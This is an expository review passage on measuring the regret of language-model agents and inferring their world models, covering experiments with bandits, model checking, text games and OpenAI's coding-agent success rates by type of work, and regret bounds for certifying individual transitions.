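When chance affects the outcome of a task, researchers can measure regret directly only if they can calculate the best possible success rate. This calculation requires every transition probability, so they use environments small enough to list in full. Examples are *bandits* (rows of buttons that give rewards at different rates), grid worlds, short text games, and simple card and board games.

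A computer finds the optimum by working backwards from the goal. For the goal of reaching a certain state, the best possible chance of success from state s is

V*(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and V* is 1 once the agent has reached the goal. Suppose a shop accepts a customer's card 80% of the time. Alternatively, the customer can log in first, which works 90% of the time, and then use a saved card, which works 95% of the time. Any failure ends the session. The second route succeeds 85.5% of the time, so V* is 0.855, and an agent that always takes the first has a regret of 0.06. For a goal with several sub-goals, the state must also record which one comes next. Twenty states and a depth of 101 give about 2,000 combinations, which is easy to compute, but a real web shop has far too many states and nobody knows its probabilities.

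### Goals written in temporal logic

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, complete descriptions of three small environments, including the transition probabilities. The goals were in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "avoid collisions until you reach the goal". Richens and colleagues define their goals in a similar language.

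The language models wrote the weights of a small neural network, number by number, and this network chose the actions in the environments. A *model checker*, a program that computes the probability of success instead of estimating it from trial runs, then compared each network with the optimum. In all 18 runs, the first network reached the best possible probability of success, so its regret was zero.

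This is the clearest case of zero regret for a system built on a language model, but it covers very few goals. Each network also has a single goal built into its weights, so it is not a goal-conditioned policy. Gross tested six networks, written for two transport jobs, on three jobs. Four still succeeded with probability 1 and two did not. The whole pipeline, which takes a goal and returns a network, is closer to the theorem's agent. But its prompt already contains the world model, so its success shows that the language models can plan with a world model they are given.

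In another experiment, Gross let a model correct its network using a list of optimal actions. In one run, the corrected network agreed with the list in 98.4% of states but no longer met a safety requirement. A high share of correct actions therefore does not guarantee low regret, because one wrong action in an important state can cause failure.

### Accurate enough estimates, worse choices

In *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026), language models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. The environment was a simulated coding job with 46 states and some hidden variables, and each move took a certain number of minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 read a one-page description and estimated the probability of each move's possible outcomes. A standard algorithm then used these estimates to compute the policy with the lowest expected time. For comparison, Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 5 also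 chose moves directly.

| How the moves were chosen | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| By Opus 5.5, with a quick judgment | 33.0 |
| By Opus 5, after reasoning | 32.2 |
| By the algorithm, from Opus 5.5's estimates | 29.9 |
| By the algorithm, from the true probabilities | 29.9 |
| By an algorithm that also tracks the hidden variables | 27.9 |

The models' own choices led to costs 15% to 18% higher than those in the last row. The theorems measure regret by the chance of success, so this difference in cost is not regret in their sense. But the experiment shows how an agent can have useful estimates and still choose badly, which is one way to have a world model and miss the regret bound.

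The equal costs in the third and fourth rows do not prove that the estimates were accurate. In many decision problems, the best action changes only at a few values of a probability. In another of Vatsa and Eiers's examples, software must decide how to handle a failed test that may not point to a real error. Once rerunning the test is no longer worthwhile, the best action changes only where the probability of a real error is 0.125 or 0.75, so estimates of 0.3 and 0.5 lead to the same action. Probe goals avoid this problem because the observer can vary k to move the switching point through the whole range.

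A Claude model also wrote the simulated world and its probabilities, which may have made them unusually easy for Claude to guess.

### Training to predict and training to succeed

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, trained the two abilities separately. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and handles household objects. One kind of training rewarded the model for predicting the next observation, and another for completing tasks. The table shows success on unfamiliar tasks:

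| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| Prediction, by imitating the exact text of the next observation | 2.1% |
| Prediction, with a reward for getting its meaning right | 31.8% |
| Tasks only | 71.9% |
| Prediction with a reward for meaning, then tasks | 81.8% |

Xu and colleagues report success rates, not regret. If every task can be completed, the average regret is one minus the success rate. It would then be 0.18 for the best version, and 0.13 on familiar tasks, where it succeeded 87.0% of the time.

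Training on prediction alone left regret high, at 0.68 or more, so learning about an environment was not enough to make the model act well in it. The version trained only on tasks had much lower regret, although it predicted observations less well than the version trained on both. This is consistent with the theorems, which allow an agent's choices to reflect knowledge that the agent can't put into words. Asking an agent for predictions therefore can't replace testing its choices.

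### Language models against a Q-learning agent

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, compared language models with a Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how good each move is in each position. They invented a two-player game, FLUX, that begins with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. On each turn, a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the sum exceeds 20. If neither happens by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and the Amplifier wins otherwise.

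GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each played 200 games against the Q-learning agent, half in each role. The language models won 11% of the games and the Q-learning agent won 79%. Alaswad and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to invalid moves. The language models had the rules in their prompts, while the Q-learning agent had practised for 30,000 games in an exact simulator.

FLUX is simple enough to work out optimal play by hand, and the Q-learning agent does not play optimally. The Amplifier can always win by doubling a 1 whenever the row contains one. Only a 1 can disappear in a single move, and the row starts with two of them. The Shrinker can remove one, but the Amplifier then turns the other into a 2. After that, the Shrinker can create only one new 1 per turn, which the Amplifier immediately doubles, so at least four numbers are left at move 15.

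The best possible success rate for the Amplifier is thus 1 against any opponent. The language models won 10% to 16% of their games in this role, a regret of 0.84 to 0.90. An Amplifier that moved at random won 10.5% of its games against the same opponent, while a simple hand-written rule with one-move lookahead won all 1,000 of its games.

The Shrinker's best possible win rate against a perfect opponent is 0, so regret would be undefined. The models won 6% to 14% of their games as the Shrinker, which shows that the Q-learning agent made mistakes as the Amplifier. If that agent always plays the same move in the same position, some sequence of moves beats it every time, so the best possible win rate against it is 1 and the models' regret was 0.86 to 0.94.

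These regrets are far too high for Cifuentes's theorem. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026.

### Reasoning about chance

In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on 3,200 small decision problems with a known optimum. They then tested it on new problems, with two example runs by the optimal policy in its prompt. It earned 3% less reward than the optimal policy over 5 steps and 15% less over 10 or 15 steps. When the examples came from random play instead, it earned about 20% less over 5 steps, so much of its success seems to have depended on seeing good actions.

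The best measurements of regret under uncertainty come from Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some are temporarily unavailable, and then has to name the button that favours red. Since the game picks this button afresh each time, no policy can know the answer in advance. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best possible success rate is 67.8%. The other success rates and regrets below follow from their published losses:

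| Player | Success | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, extended reasoning | 63% | 0.08 |
| Humans | 61% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 60% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5, little reasoning | 45% | 0.34 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0.63 |

GPT-5 mini fails in 37% of games, but its regret is only 0.08, because even a perfect player fails in 32%. The regrets in the table are averages that give more weight to longer games, where the best possible success is higher.

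Extended reasoning mainly helped models interpret the evidence they collected. It reduced their losses from bad final answers by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points. All the models collected evidence less efficiently than the human players. This could matter for a test in which an agent has to discover the transition probabilities itself.

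A correct answer can also come from a faulty rule. In one game, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had seen three reds in four presses of button A and five in seven of button C. It chose A because A had the higher share of reds, and A was the correct choice. But under this rule, one red in one press would rank above nine in ten, although nine in ten is 22 times stronger evidence. Finding out how an agent weighs chances therefore requires varying the odds systematically, as the probe goals do.

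### Regret in repeated play

An earlier line of research uses the word "regret" for something else. Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, studied language models that make the same kind of decision over many rounds, including repeated games against each other. In this field, regret usually means *external regret*, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by always choosing the single best action in hindsight:

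R = max over a of Σ f_t(a) − Σ f_t(a_t)

Here f_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, a_t is the action the agent chose, and both sums run over all rounds. An agent is "no-regret" if its average regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed to be no-regret in some simple cases.

External regret can be zero when the theorems' regret is high. Suppose the left button pays one dollar in odd rounds and the right button pays one dollar in even rounds. An agent that always presses left earns as much as the best fixed action, so its external regret is zero. But if the goal is to be paid in both of the next two rounds, its regret δ is 1, because it never succeeds and an agent that presses the paying button each round always does.

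An agent can also have external regret when no policy could have done better. If an agent guesses 100 tosses of a fair coin, no policy can average more than 50 correct guesses. Always guessing whichever side came up more often would have given about 54 on average, so the agent's external regret averages about 4.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) compares the learner with an optimal policy instead of a fixed action, which is closer to the theorems. In a bandit whose payout rates never change, always pressing the best button is an optimal policy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines cumulative regret as the loss relative to this policy. But cumulative regret adds up lost reward over time, while δ is the fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving one goal falls short of the best possible chance. So a result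 from this literature, such as GPT-4's failure, can't be put into the theorems' formulas.

### The skill that probe goals require

To do well on a probe goal, an agent must know a transition probability, work out which of two ranges of outcomes is more likely, choose the corresponding first action, and continue until it has made every attempt. None of these experiments tests the whole sequence. In Guiomar and colleagues' task, the agent knows the probabilities and has to work out which button they belong to, whereas a probe goal requires it to forecast how often a known event will happen.

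An agent that can run code can calculate a binomial probability exactly, and some agents can carry out hundreds of simple steps without an error, so the arithmetic need not be an obstacle. The main uncertainty is whether an agent will use what it has learned from acting in an environment when it makes these choices.

No published study appears to have run Richens and colleagues' extraction algorithm on a language-model agent. The agents in their own experiment had an explicit model and a planner.

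### What a direct test would involve

An experimenter could use the same kind of environment, with 20 states and 5 actions. The states and actions should have meaningless names, so that the agent can't guess the probabilities from ordinary knowledge. The agent would learn them either from a record of 10,000 random steps or by exploring for 10,000 steps itself. Supplying the record would test how well the agent uses evidence, separately from how well it collects it.

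With 50 attempts per goal, the 2,000 transitions again require about 100,000 probe goals, each of depth 101. For an agent that acts at random with a regret of at most 0.2, Cifuentes's bound then guarantees an error of at most 0.13 at p = 0.5.

To read off the implied model, the experimenter needs only the agent's first action on each goal. The agent must start each time from the same saved copy, with the same memory, because otherwise earlier questions could change its answers. Checking the regret assumption requires complete runs. If an agent takes ten steps per attempt, including the way back to the right state, a run takes about 500 actions. The approximate costs are:

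| Measurement | Agent actions |
|---|---|
| First action on every probe goal, once | 100,000 |
| First actions with binary search, once | 12,000 |
| First actions with binary search, 11 times each | 132,000 |
| 299 complete runs on randomly chosen goals | 150,000 |
| Success rate on every goal, to within 5 percentage points | 19 billion |

At ten cents each, the actions in the third row would cost $13,200, which is less than ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra cost. Those in the last row would cost $1.9 billion.

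Fortunately, the experimenter can avoid most of that cost. After the first action, the agent cannot influence whether an attempt succeeds. It can only fail to complete the attempts. Since the experimenter knows p, the success rate is

V = c (qF + (1 − q)(1 − F))

where F is the chance that the better branch succeeds, q is the probability that the agent chooses it, and c is the probability that the agent carries on as long as it can still win. This assumes that c is the same for both branches and doesn't depend on how the attempts turn out. In the shop with p = 0.9, ten attempts and k = 8, F is 0.74. An agent that presses the right button 80% of the time and always finishes has a regret of 0.13. If it gives up in one run out of twenty, its regret rises to 0.17.

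If the agent never gave up, the 299 complete runs would show with 95% confidence that c averages more than 99%, but not that it exceeds 99% for every goal. An experimenter could remove this uncertainty by having ordinary software carry out the attempts after the agent's first action. The system under test would then be the agent together with that software, and its regret would depend only on the first actions.

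How the experimenter searches for the switching point also affects the result. The algorithm in the 2025 proof tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping when the agent first presses A. An agent that flips a coin would stop the search at k = 2 on average, giving an estimated probability of about 0.03. If every action has five equally likely outcomes, three quarters of the 2,000 transitions are impossible, so the mean error would be only about 0.065, even though the agent chooses at random. With binary search, the same agent would have a mean error of about 0.46. The experimenter should therefore test at least some transitions at every k, and report the errors for possible and impossible transitions separately.

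The experimenter could give the agent each goal as a short instruction instead of a full logical formula. For example, the agent could be told to press A and then have action 3 in state 7 lead to state 12 at most 40 times in 50 attempts, or to press B and then have it do so more than 40 times. To calculate the optimum, the experimenter can add counters for attempts and successes to the description of the environment. The goal then becomes a short formula that a model checker can handle.

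The agent might misunderstand such a sentence or prefer the option it reads first. The experimenter should therefore swap the buttons, reverse the order of the options and use several wordings. If the implied probabilities change with the wording, they reflect the prompt as well as the environment. Answers that name neither button count as failures. Guiomar and colleagues found that some models often gave such answers, though less often with extended reasoning.

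The prompt must not state the transition probabilities. An agent that read them could do well on every goal, and the theorem would correctly imply that it had a world model. But the experimenter would only recover the numbers in the prompt. A useful control is to ask the same questions of a copy of the agent that has no experience of the environment. If its implied probabilities are as accurate as the experienced agent's, the information must have come from the prompt or the way the test was built.

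## Success that differs by type of work

In a test environment with 20 states, an experimenter can calculate an agent's regret on every goal. Nobody can list the states of a real workplace, so an employer can only count how often agents finish the jobs people give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which came out in November, estimates this for the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

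| Work | Period | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four human hours | March | 23% |
| Tasks of two to four human hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours | March | 13% |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

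Monitoring a training run means watching for problems while a new model trains. Serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The gap in success between these two kinds of work is more than twice the improvement from March to October on tasks of either length.

### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI described its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent classified whether the coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It used only tasks whose outcomes it could determine, and left out those where the classifier was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

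Leaving out uncertain cases can raise or lower the measured success rate. If 30% of the tasks had an uncertain outcome and the agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Classifier errors would tend to make success rates for different types of work look more similar. If the classifier misclassified one success in ten and one failure in ten, true success rates of 86% and 19% would appear as 79% and 25%.

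The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. This matters because in the September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Under the theorems, an agent and a researcher who corrects it form a different policy from the agent alone. But researchers may step in when the agent would have succeeded without them. If those runs count as failures, the published failure rate is higher than the agent's own.

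Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed between March and October. Suppose an agent always completes 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers first give it only serving tasks and later make monitoring 39% of its work, its overall success rate rises from 25% to 46% even though the agent has not improved. The two averages alone are not enough to tell whether the actual increase came about this way.

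The agents were also changing. OpenAI attributes part of the rise in its researchers' spending on agents to more expensive models and changes in the harness. The figures of 79% and 25% cover eleven weeks, so they may average over several policies.

### Work that researchers seldom delegate

A success rate on delegated tasks is weak evidence about the work that people keep for themselves. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output.

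METR has tested some work of this kind independently. According to Newsroom America, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is easier to apply where a program can check the result, and this may explain why models are better at coding than at judgment.

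OpenAI's researchers made a similar complaint. In interviews summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the weakness may be shrinking.

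If people can design evaluations that METR's staff find useful, the best possible success rate on that task is above zero. An agent that always fails at this task therefore has a regret of 1 on it, even if the agent writes code well.

### How one weak category breaks a uniform bound

The 2025 theorem and Cifuentes's extension both assume a single limit on regret that applies to every goal in the set. Judging by OpenAI's figure for serving code alone, its agents probably exceed a limit of 1/2.

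If the agents' regret were at most 1/2 on every serving task, they would reach at least half the best possible success rate on each task, and so at least half the average of those rates overall. They succeeded only 25% of the time, so the best possible rates would have to average 50% or less. That is unlikely for programming tasks, because the best possible policy may happen to contain the right code from the start. Unless the classifier or needless interventions account for many of the failures, at least one serving task must have a regret above 1/2. Adding monitoring tasks to the set does not bring the agents within the limit, because a worst-case limit must still hold for the serving tasks.

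The 79% success rate for monitoring is an average, so it would not establish a worst-case limit even if the set contained only monitoring tasks. However, since the average failure rate is 0.21, an agent can fail more than half the time on at most 42% of monitoring tasks (0.21/0.5), so its regret must be 1/2 or less on at least 58% of them. For serving code, the agents can reach a 50% success rate on at most half of the tasks, and might not reach it on any.

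A researcher normally assigns a task once, so OpenAI cannot tell from its records which tasks belong to the good 58%. It could find out by rerunning the tasks from saved copies. It would also have to check that success at monitoring requires noticing problems. If four runs in five have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem would be right 80% of the time.

### Repeating a task that sometimes fails

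Lu and colleagues argue that a uniform limit is the wrong thing to ask for, because agents in large environments are always better at some things than at others. They support this with their proposition that an imperfect agent's regret passes any limit below 1 once a goal is repeated often enough. If the agent's regret on the goal is more than γ, it breaks a limit of δ after N repetitions, where

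N ≥ log(1 − δ) / log(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.21, three repetitions are enough to exceed a limit of 1/2, and ten are enough to exceed 0.9.

The proposition covers only *deterministic Markovian* policies. Such a policy always takes the same action for a given goal and state, whatever happened before. This is a severe restriction for goals with several steps. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with five positions and has to reach the left end and then the right end. To reach the left end, it must go left from the second position. When it returns to that position on its way to the right end, it must go right, but its policy sends it left again. The agent can never achieve this goal, so its regret is already 1 at a depth of 2.

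Language-model agents have a record of what they have done, so they don't have this problem. For agents with memory, the proposition's conclusion can be false. For example, an agent might have a regret of 0.1 on one goal and act perfectly on all others, including those that contain the first goal. Its worst-case regret would then be 0.1 at every depth.

Such an agent is possible in theory but hard to imagine in practice. An agent that gets serving code right 25% of the time will probably not do better when it has to write three such programs in a row. If its failures are independent, it will get all three right less than 2% of the time. The case against a uniform limit for present agents therefore depends more on measurements like OpenAI's than on the proposition.

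### Goals that isolate one transition

Lu and colleagues look for individual transitions that an agent has demonstrably understood, rather than a uniform limit. This requires goals whose best possible success rate depends only on one transition probability.

In the web shop, the agent could meet such a goal in two ways. It could press A and then reach the confirmation page in exactly r of n payment attempts, or press B and then reach it in exactly r + 1 of the n. As with the 2025 probe goals, the best possible chance of success on each branch depends only on the probability p that a payment works.

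Comparing the two branches gives

P(exactly r + 1) / P(exactly r) = (n − r)/(r + 1) × p/(1 − p)

This ratio is greater than 1 if p is above (r + 1)/(n + 1). With ten attempts, a perfect agent therefore switches from B to A when r increases enough for (r + 1)/11 to pass p. If p is 0.5, the agent presses B at r = 4, where the threshold is 5/11, and A at r = 5, where it is 6/11. The observer estimates p as the midpoint of these two thresholds, which is 5.5/11, or 0.5.

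For an agent whose regret on all these goals is at most δ, Lu and colleagues proved that

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

The policy must be deterministic, and δ must be below 1/2. In this formula, n is the number of attempts, so the goals have a depth of 2n + 1. For n = 10 and p = 0.5, the depth is 21, and the bound is about 0.16 for δ = 0.2 (the sum of the two terms, 0.076 and 0.083) and about 0.05 for δ = 0.01.

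The next table compares this with the 2025 bound for the same number of attempts, again with p = 0.5:

| Largest regret δ | Lu and colleagues, 10 attempts | 2025 bound, 10 attempts | Lu and colleagues, 100 attempts | 2025 bound, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

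The new bound is much tighter for almost perfect agents. At δ = 0.2, it is slightly tighter with ten attempts but looser with a hundred. At δ = 0.4, it guarantees nothing, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by more than 0.5. With ten attempts, the bound stops guaranteeing anything at a regret of about 0.36, although the theorem formally allows any regret below 1/2.

This happens because an agent can choose a neighbouring number with little regret. At p = 0.5, the chance of exactly five successes in ten is 24.6%, and the chance of exactly four is 20.5%. An agent that wrongly prefers four has a regret of only 0.17, which a limit of 0.2 permits, and the observer would then estimate p as 0.41. More attempts do not remove this error, because the probabilities of neighbouring numbers become more nearly equal as n grows, so the second term of the bound does not depend on n. On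 the probe goals of the 2025 proof, by contrast, the agent compares "at most k" with "more than k", and with enough attempts even a small error about p leads to high regret at some k.

### Why certification needs the true probability

An observer who wants to use this bound first has to know that the agent's regret is below δ on the goals for that transition. Lu and colleagues check this with an algorithm that asks for the agent's first action at every r from 0 to n − 1. Each answer limits what p can be if the agent's regret is no more than δ. If the agent presses A,

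p ≤ (r + 1) / (n + 1 − δ(n − r))

and if it presses B,

p ≥ (r + 1)(1 − δ) / (n + 1 − δ(r + 1))

The algorithm combines these limits into an interval and certifies the transition if the true p lies inside it.

Suppose p is 0.5, there are ten attempts, and δ is 0.01. An agent whose estimate of p is 0.5 switches at r = 5. This gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.55, and the transition passes. An agent whose estimate of p is 0.7 still presses B at r = 6. This choice meets the regret limit only if p is at least 0.63, so the transition fails.

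The check requires an outside source for the true value p. Lu and colleagues suggest a simulator, logged data, or experiments on that part of the environment. They stress that the estimate p̂ comes from the agent's choices alone and that p is used only in the check.

But someone who knows p can compare it with p̂ directly. The certificate also shows that the agent's choices meet a particular regret limit, which helps in deciding whether to trust the agent with tasks that involve this transition. It can't be used to find a probability that nobody has measured. Errors on certified transitions are also low partly because of selection, since a transition passes only if its true probability is near the one that the agent's choices imply.

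Lu and colleagues also proved a result about what can go wrong without an outside reference. Suppose an agent's regret is above γ on every goal in some set. An observer who sees only its behaviour can then construct a false model of the environment in which the agent's regret is no more than a smaller number δ. At least one transition probability in the false model is wrong by more than

(γ − δ)V* / ((2 − δ)n)

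where V* is the best possible success rate and n is the depth. For γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, V* = 1 and n = 10, this is about 0.02. In the shop, an observer who watches an agent choose a payment method that usually fails could explain its choice by assuming that the method usually works. The agent would look competent, and the observer would have a wrong model of the shop.

### Tests in environments with 20 and 625 states

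Lu and colleagues tested their method on agents that had taken 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents treated all outcomes of untried actions as equally likely and planned with the resulting model. The researchers sampled 100 transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. For those that passed at δ = 0.01 and n = 100, their bound exceeded the mean error by about 0.007, while the 2025 bound exceeded it by 0.053.

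A second experiment used a maze with 625 cells, in which the agent could move in four directions or stay still. The researchers ran the certification with δ = 0.1 and n = 100. They then placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent planned the shortest route according to its own model. It consistently found a nearly optimal route to the key and then the door, but moved erratically and often in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper.

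The maze shows that an agent can do well on a long task if it understands the parts of the environment it depends on. It is weaker evidence for the certification itself, since the researchers chose the locations after comparing the agent's choices with the true probabilities. As in the 2025 experiment, the agents planned with an explicit model. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail the check, since bad planning could also cause a failure.

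### Intents and affordances

Lu and colleagues' method certifies single transitions, but people usually describe work in larger units. Khetarpal and colleagues use *abstract actions*, such as "pick up the orange block", each of which consists of many small movements of a robot arm.

An *intent* describes what should happen when the agent carries out an abstract action in a given state. Formally, it is a probability distribution over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from the start of the abstract action to its end. The agent satisfies the intent to degree ζ if the distance between this distribution and what actually happens is at most ζ, using a distance measure the user chooses.

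Suppose the intent is that the block always ends up in the gripper. If we look only at the outcome and measure distance by the difference in probability, a robot next to the block that succeeds 95% of the time is at a distance of 0.05. From the other side of the room, the robot always misses the block, so its distance is 1. With a tolerance of ζ = 0.1, the robot satisfies the intent only when it is next to the block.

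An *affordance* is a pair of a state and an abstract action for which the agent satisfies the action's intent to the required degree. Picking up the block is an affordance when the gripper is next to it, but not when the gripper is across the room. The affordances determine which states and actions a partial world model has to cover.

Khetarpal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intent. *Task-agnostic* intents depend on what the robot can do and are useful in many tasks. A robot can pick up a red block with nothing on top of it whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table. *Task-specific* intents make sense only for certain jobs. Putting the red block on the blue one helps build a tower but may be a mistake if all the blocks belong in a box.

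An affordance is *distribution-robust* if, for a task drawn at random, the chance that the agent misses the intent by ζ or more is at most δ. This δ is a probability over tasks, not a regret. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the robot could fail completely at picking up the block in one task out of twenty, which a worst-case limit on regret would not allow.

Their first theorem is that any agent that achieves task-agnostic intents, given to it in language, must have a predictive partial world model. As in the 2025 theorem, the tasks are sequences in temporal logic, in which the agent takes an abstract action, gets a certain outcome and eventually reaches a goal. The conclusion covers only the relevant states and actions, so a robot's model need not predict what would happen if the robot threw a block off the table.

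This suits agents whose success varies by type of work better than a guarantee over all goals does, but someone still has to measure how well the agent satisfies the intents, and it matters who writes them. If an intent states that the robot will drop the block half the time, a robot that does so satisfies it perfectly. An agent can therefore reach a high degree of satisfaction on an undemanding intent.

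### The tabletop robot

A planner that looks several moves ahead has to consider every combination of actions, and their number grows quickly. With 20 possible actions, there are 160,000 sequences of four. If only four actions are affordances at each step, there are 256. Khetarpal and colleagues' second theorem shows that a planner can get this potentially exponential speed-up from a partial model while giving up little, and can still fall back on the full model when the list of intents is incomplete.

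The researchers first illustrated why choosing the right actions matters with a simulated robot arm that had to stack three blocks. The planner used the simulator as a perfect world model, and a program decided which actions were affordances. The researchers varied how often the program was right, and the planner did better as the program became more accurate. When the program wrongly excluded or admitted actions, the planner could fail badly despite its perfect world model, especially if it had little time to search.

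In the main experiments, a language model both selected the affordances and predicted the state that would follow each abstract action. Compared with using a language model as a full world model, this left the planner fewer actions to consider and earned higher rewards.

The first theorem assumes an agent that achieves intents. These gains do not test that premise, because the language model only made predictions and suggestions. A planner chose among the actions, and ready-made controllers moved the arm. The experiments show that a language model's partial predictions can be useful to a planner. To apply the theorem to the language model, one would have to let it choose the actions, give it intents in ordinary language, and measure how closely the results match those intents across many tasks.

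### What a partial guarantee could cover at OpenAI

OpenAI's categories are types of work, but the theorems of Lu and Khetarpal and their colleagues are about states and actions. Nobody has specified which states and transitions make up "monitoring training runs", so we cannot use either theorem to derive a guarantee from the 79%. We can still work out what such a specification would need to contain.

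For monitoring, the state might include the recent error rates of the model being trained, the condition of the hardware and the age of the last saved copy. The agent could wait, read a log, alert a person, or restart the run from the saved copy. One transition probability would be the chance that a run continues normally after a restart. If the agent did well on goals that isolate this probability, Lu and colleagues' bound would limit the agent's error about restarts, but not about anything else, such as whether a sudden rise in the error rate will pass by itself.

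OpenAI could estimate the true probability that a restart succeeds from past restarts. If it is near 0.5, OpenAI would need about 400 restarts to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Those restarts would also have to resemble the agent's. If engineers restart a run only after ruling out a hardware fault, their success rate will overestimate that of an agent that restarts after every fault. The same data would be useless for a fault that has happened only twice, and such faults may matter most for monitoring.

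Any practical description would also group states that differ in important details. Two runs may both count as "stopped with an error" when one has a faulty chip and the other has a bug in its code. The chance that a restart works then depends on the mix of faults, which changes over time. The theorems assume fixed transition probabilities, so a certificate from August may be wrong in October even if the agent has not changed.

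Certification may be easier for serving code, where the agents do worst. Compiling a program or running a test often has a fully predictable result, which an experimenter can find by running the command in a copy of the system. Lu and colleagues have a separate version of their algorithm for transitions with a probability of 0 or 1. An agent might pass this version for nearly every command it uses and still complete only a quarter of its tasks, because it chooses a poor design or tests the wrong things. An experimenter could then conclude that most of the problem lies outside the agent's model of those commands, which could not be concluded from the 25% success rate alone.

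Khetarpal and colleagues' framework would let OpenAI avoid listing every command. "Restart the run from the last saved copy" could be an abstract action, with the intent that training resumes within ten minutes and loses no more than an hour of work. OpenAI would have to write down such intents, record what happens when agents pursue them, and choose the distribution of tasks that the guarantee covers. The tasks that researchers delegate are an obvious choice, but those tasks change as agents improve. An affordance that holds in 95% of this month's tasks might hold in a much smaller share once researchers delegate harder runs.

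Lu and colleagues' certificate covers only deterministic agents, and they leave for future work its extension to agents that choose at random. Until someone extends it, OpenAI could certify only a deterministic version of its agent, and its researchers would then have to use that version.
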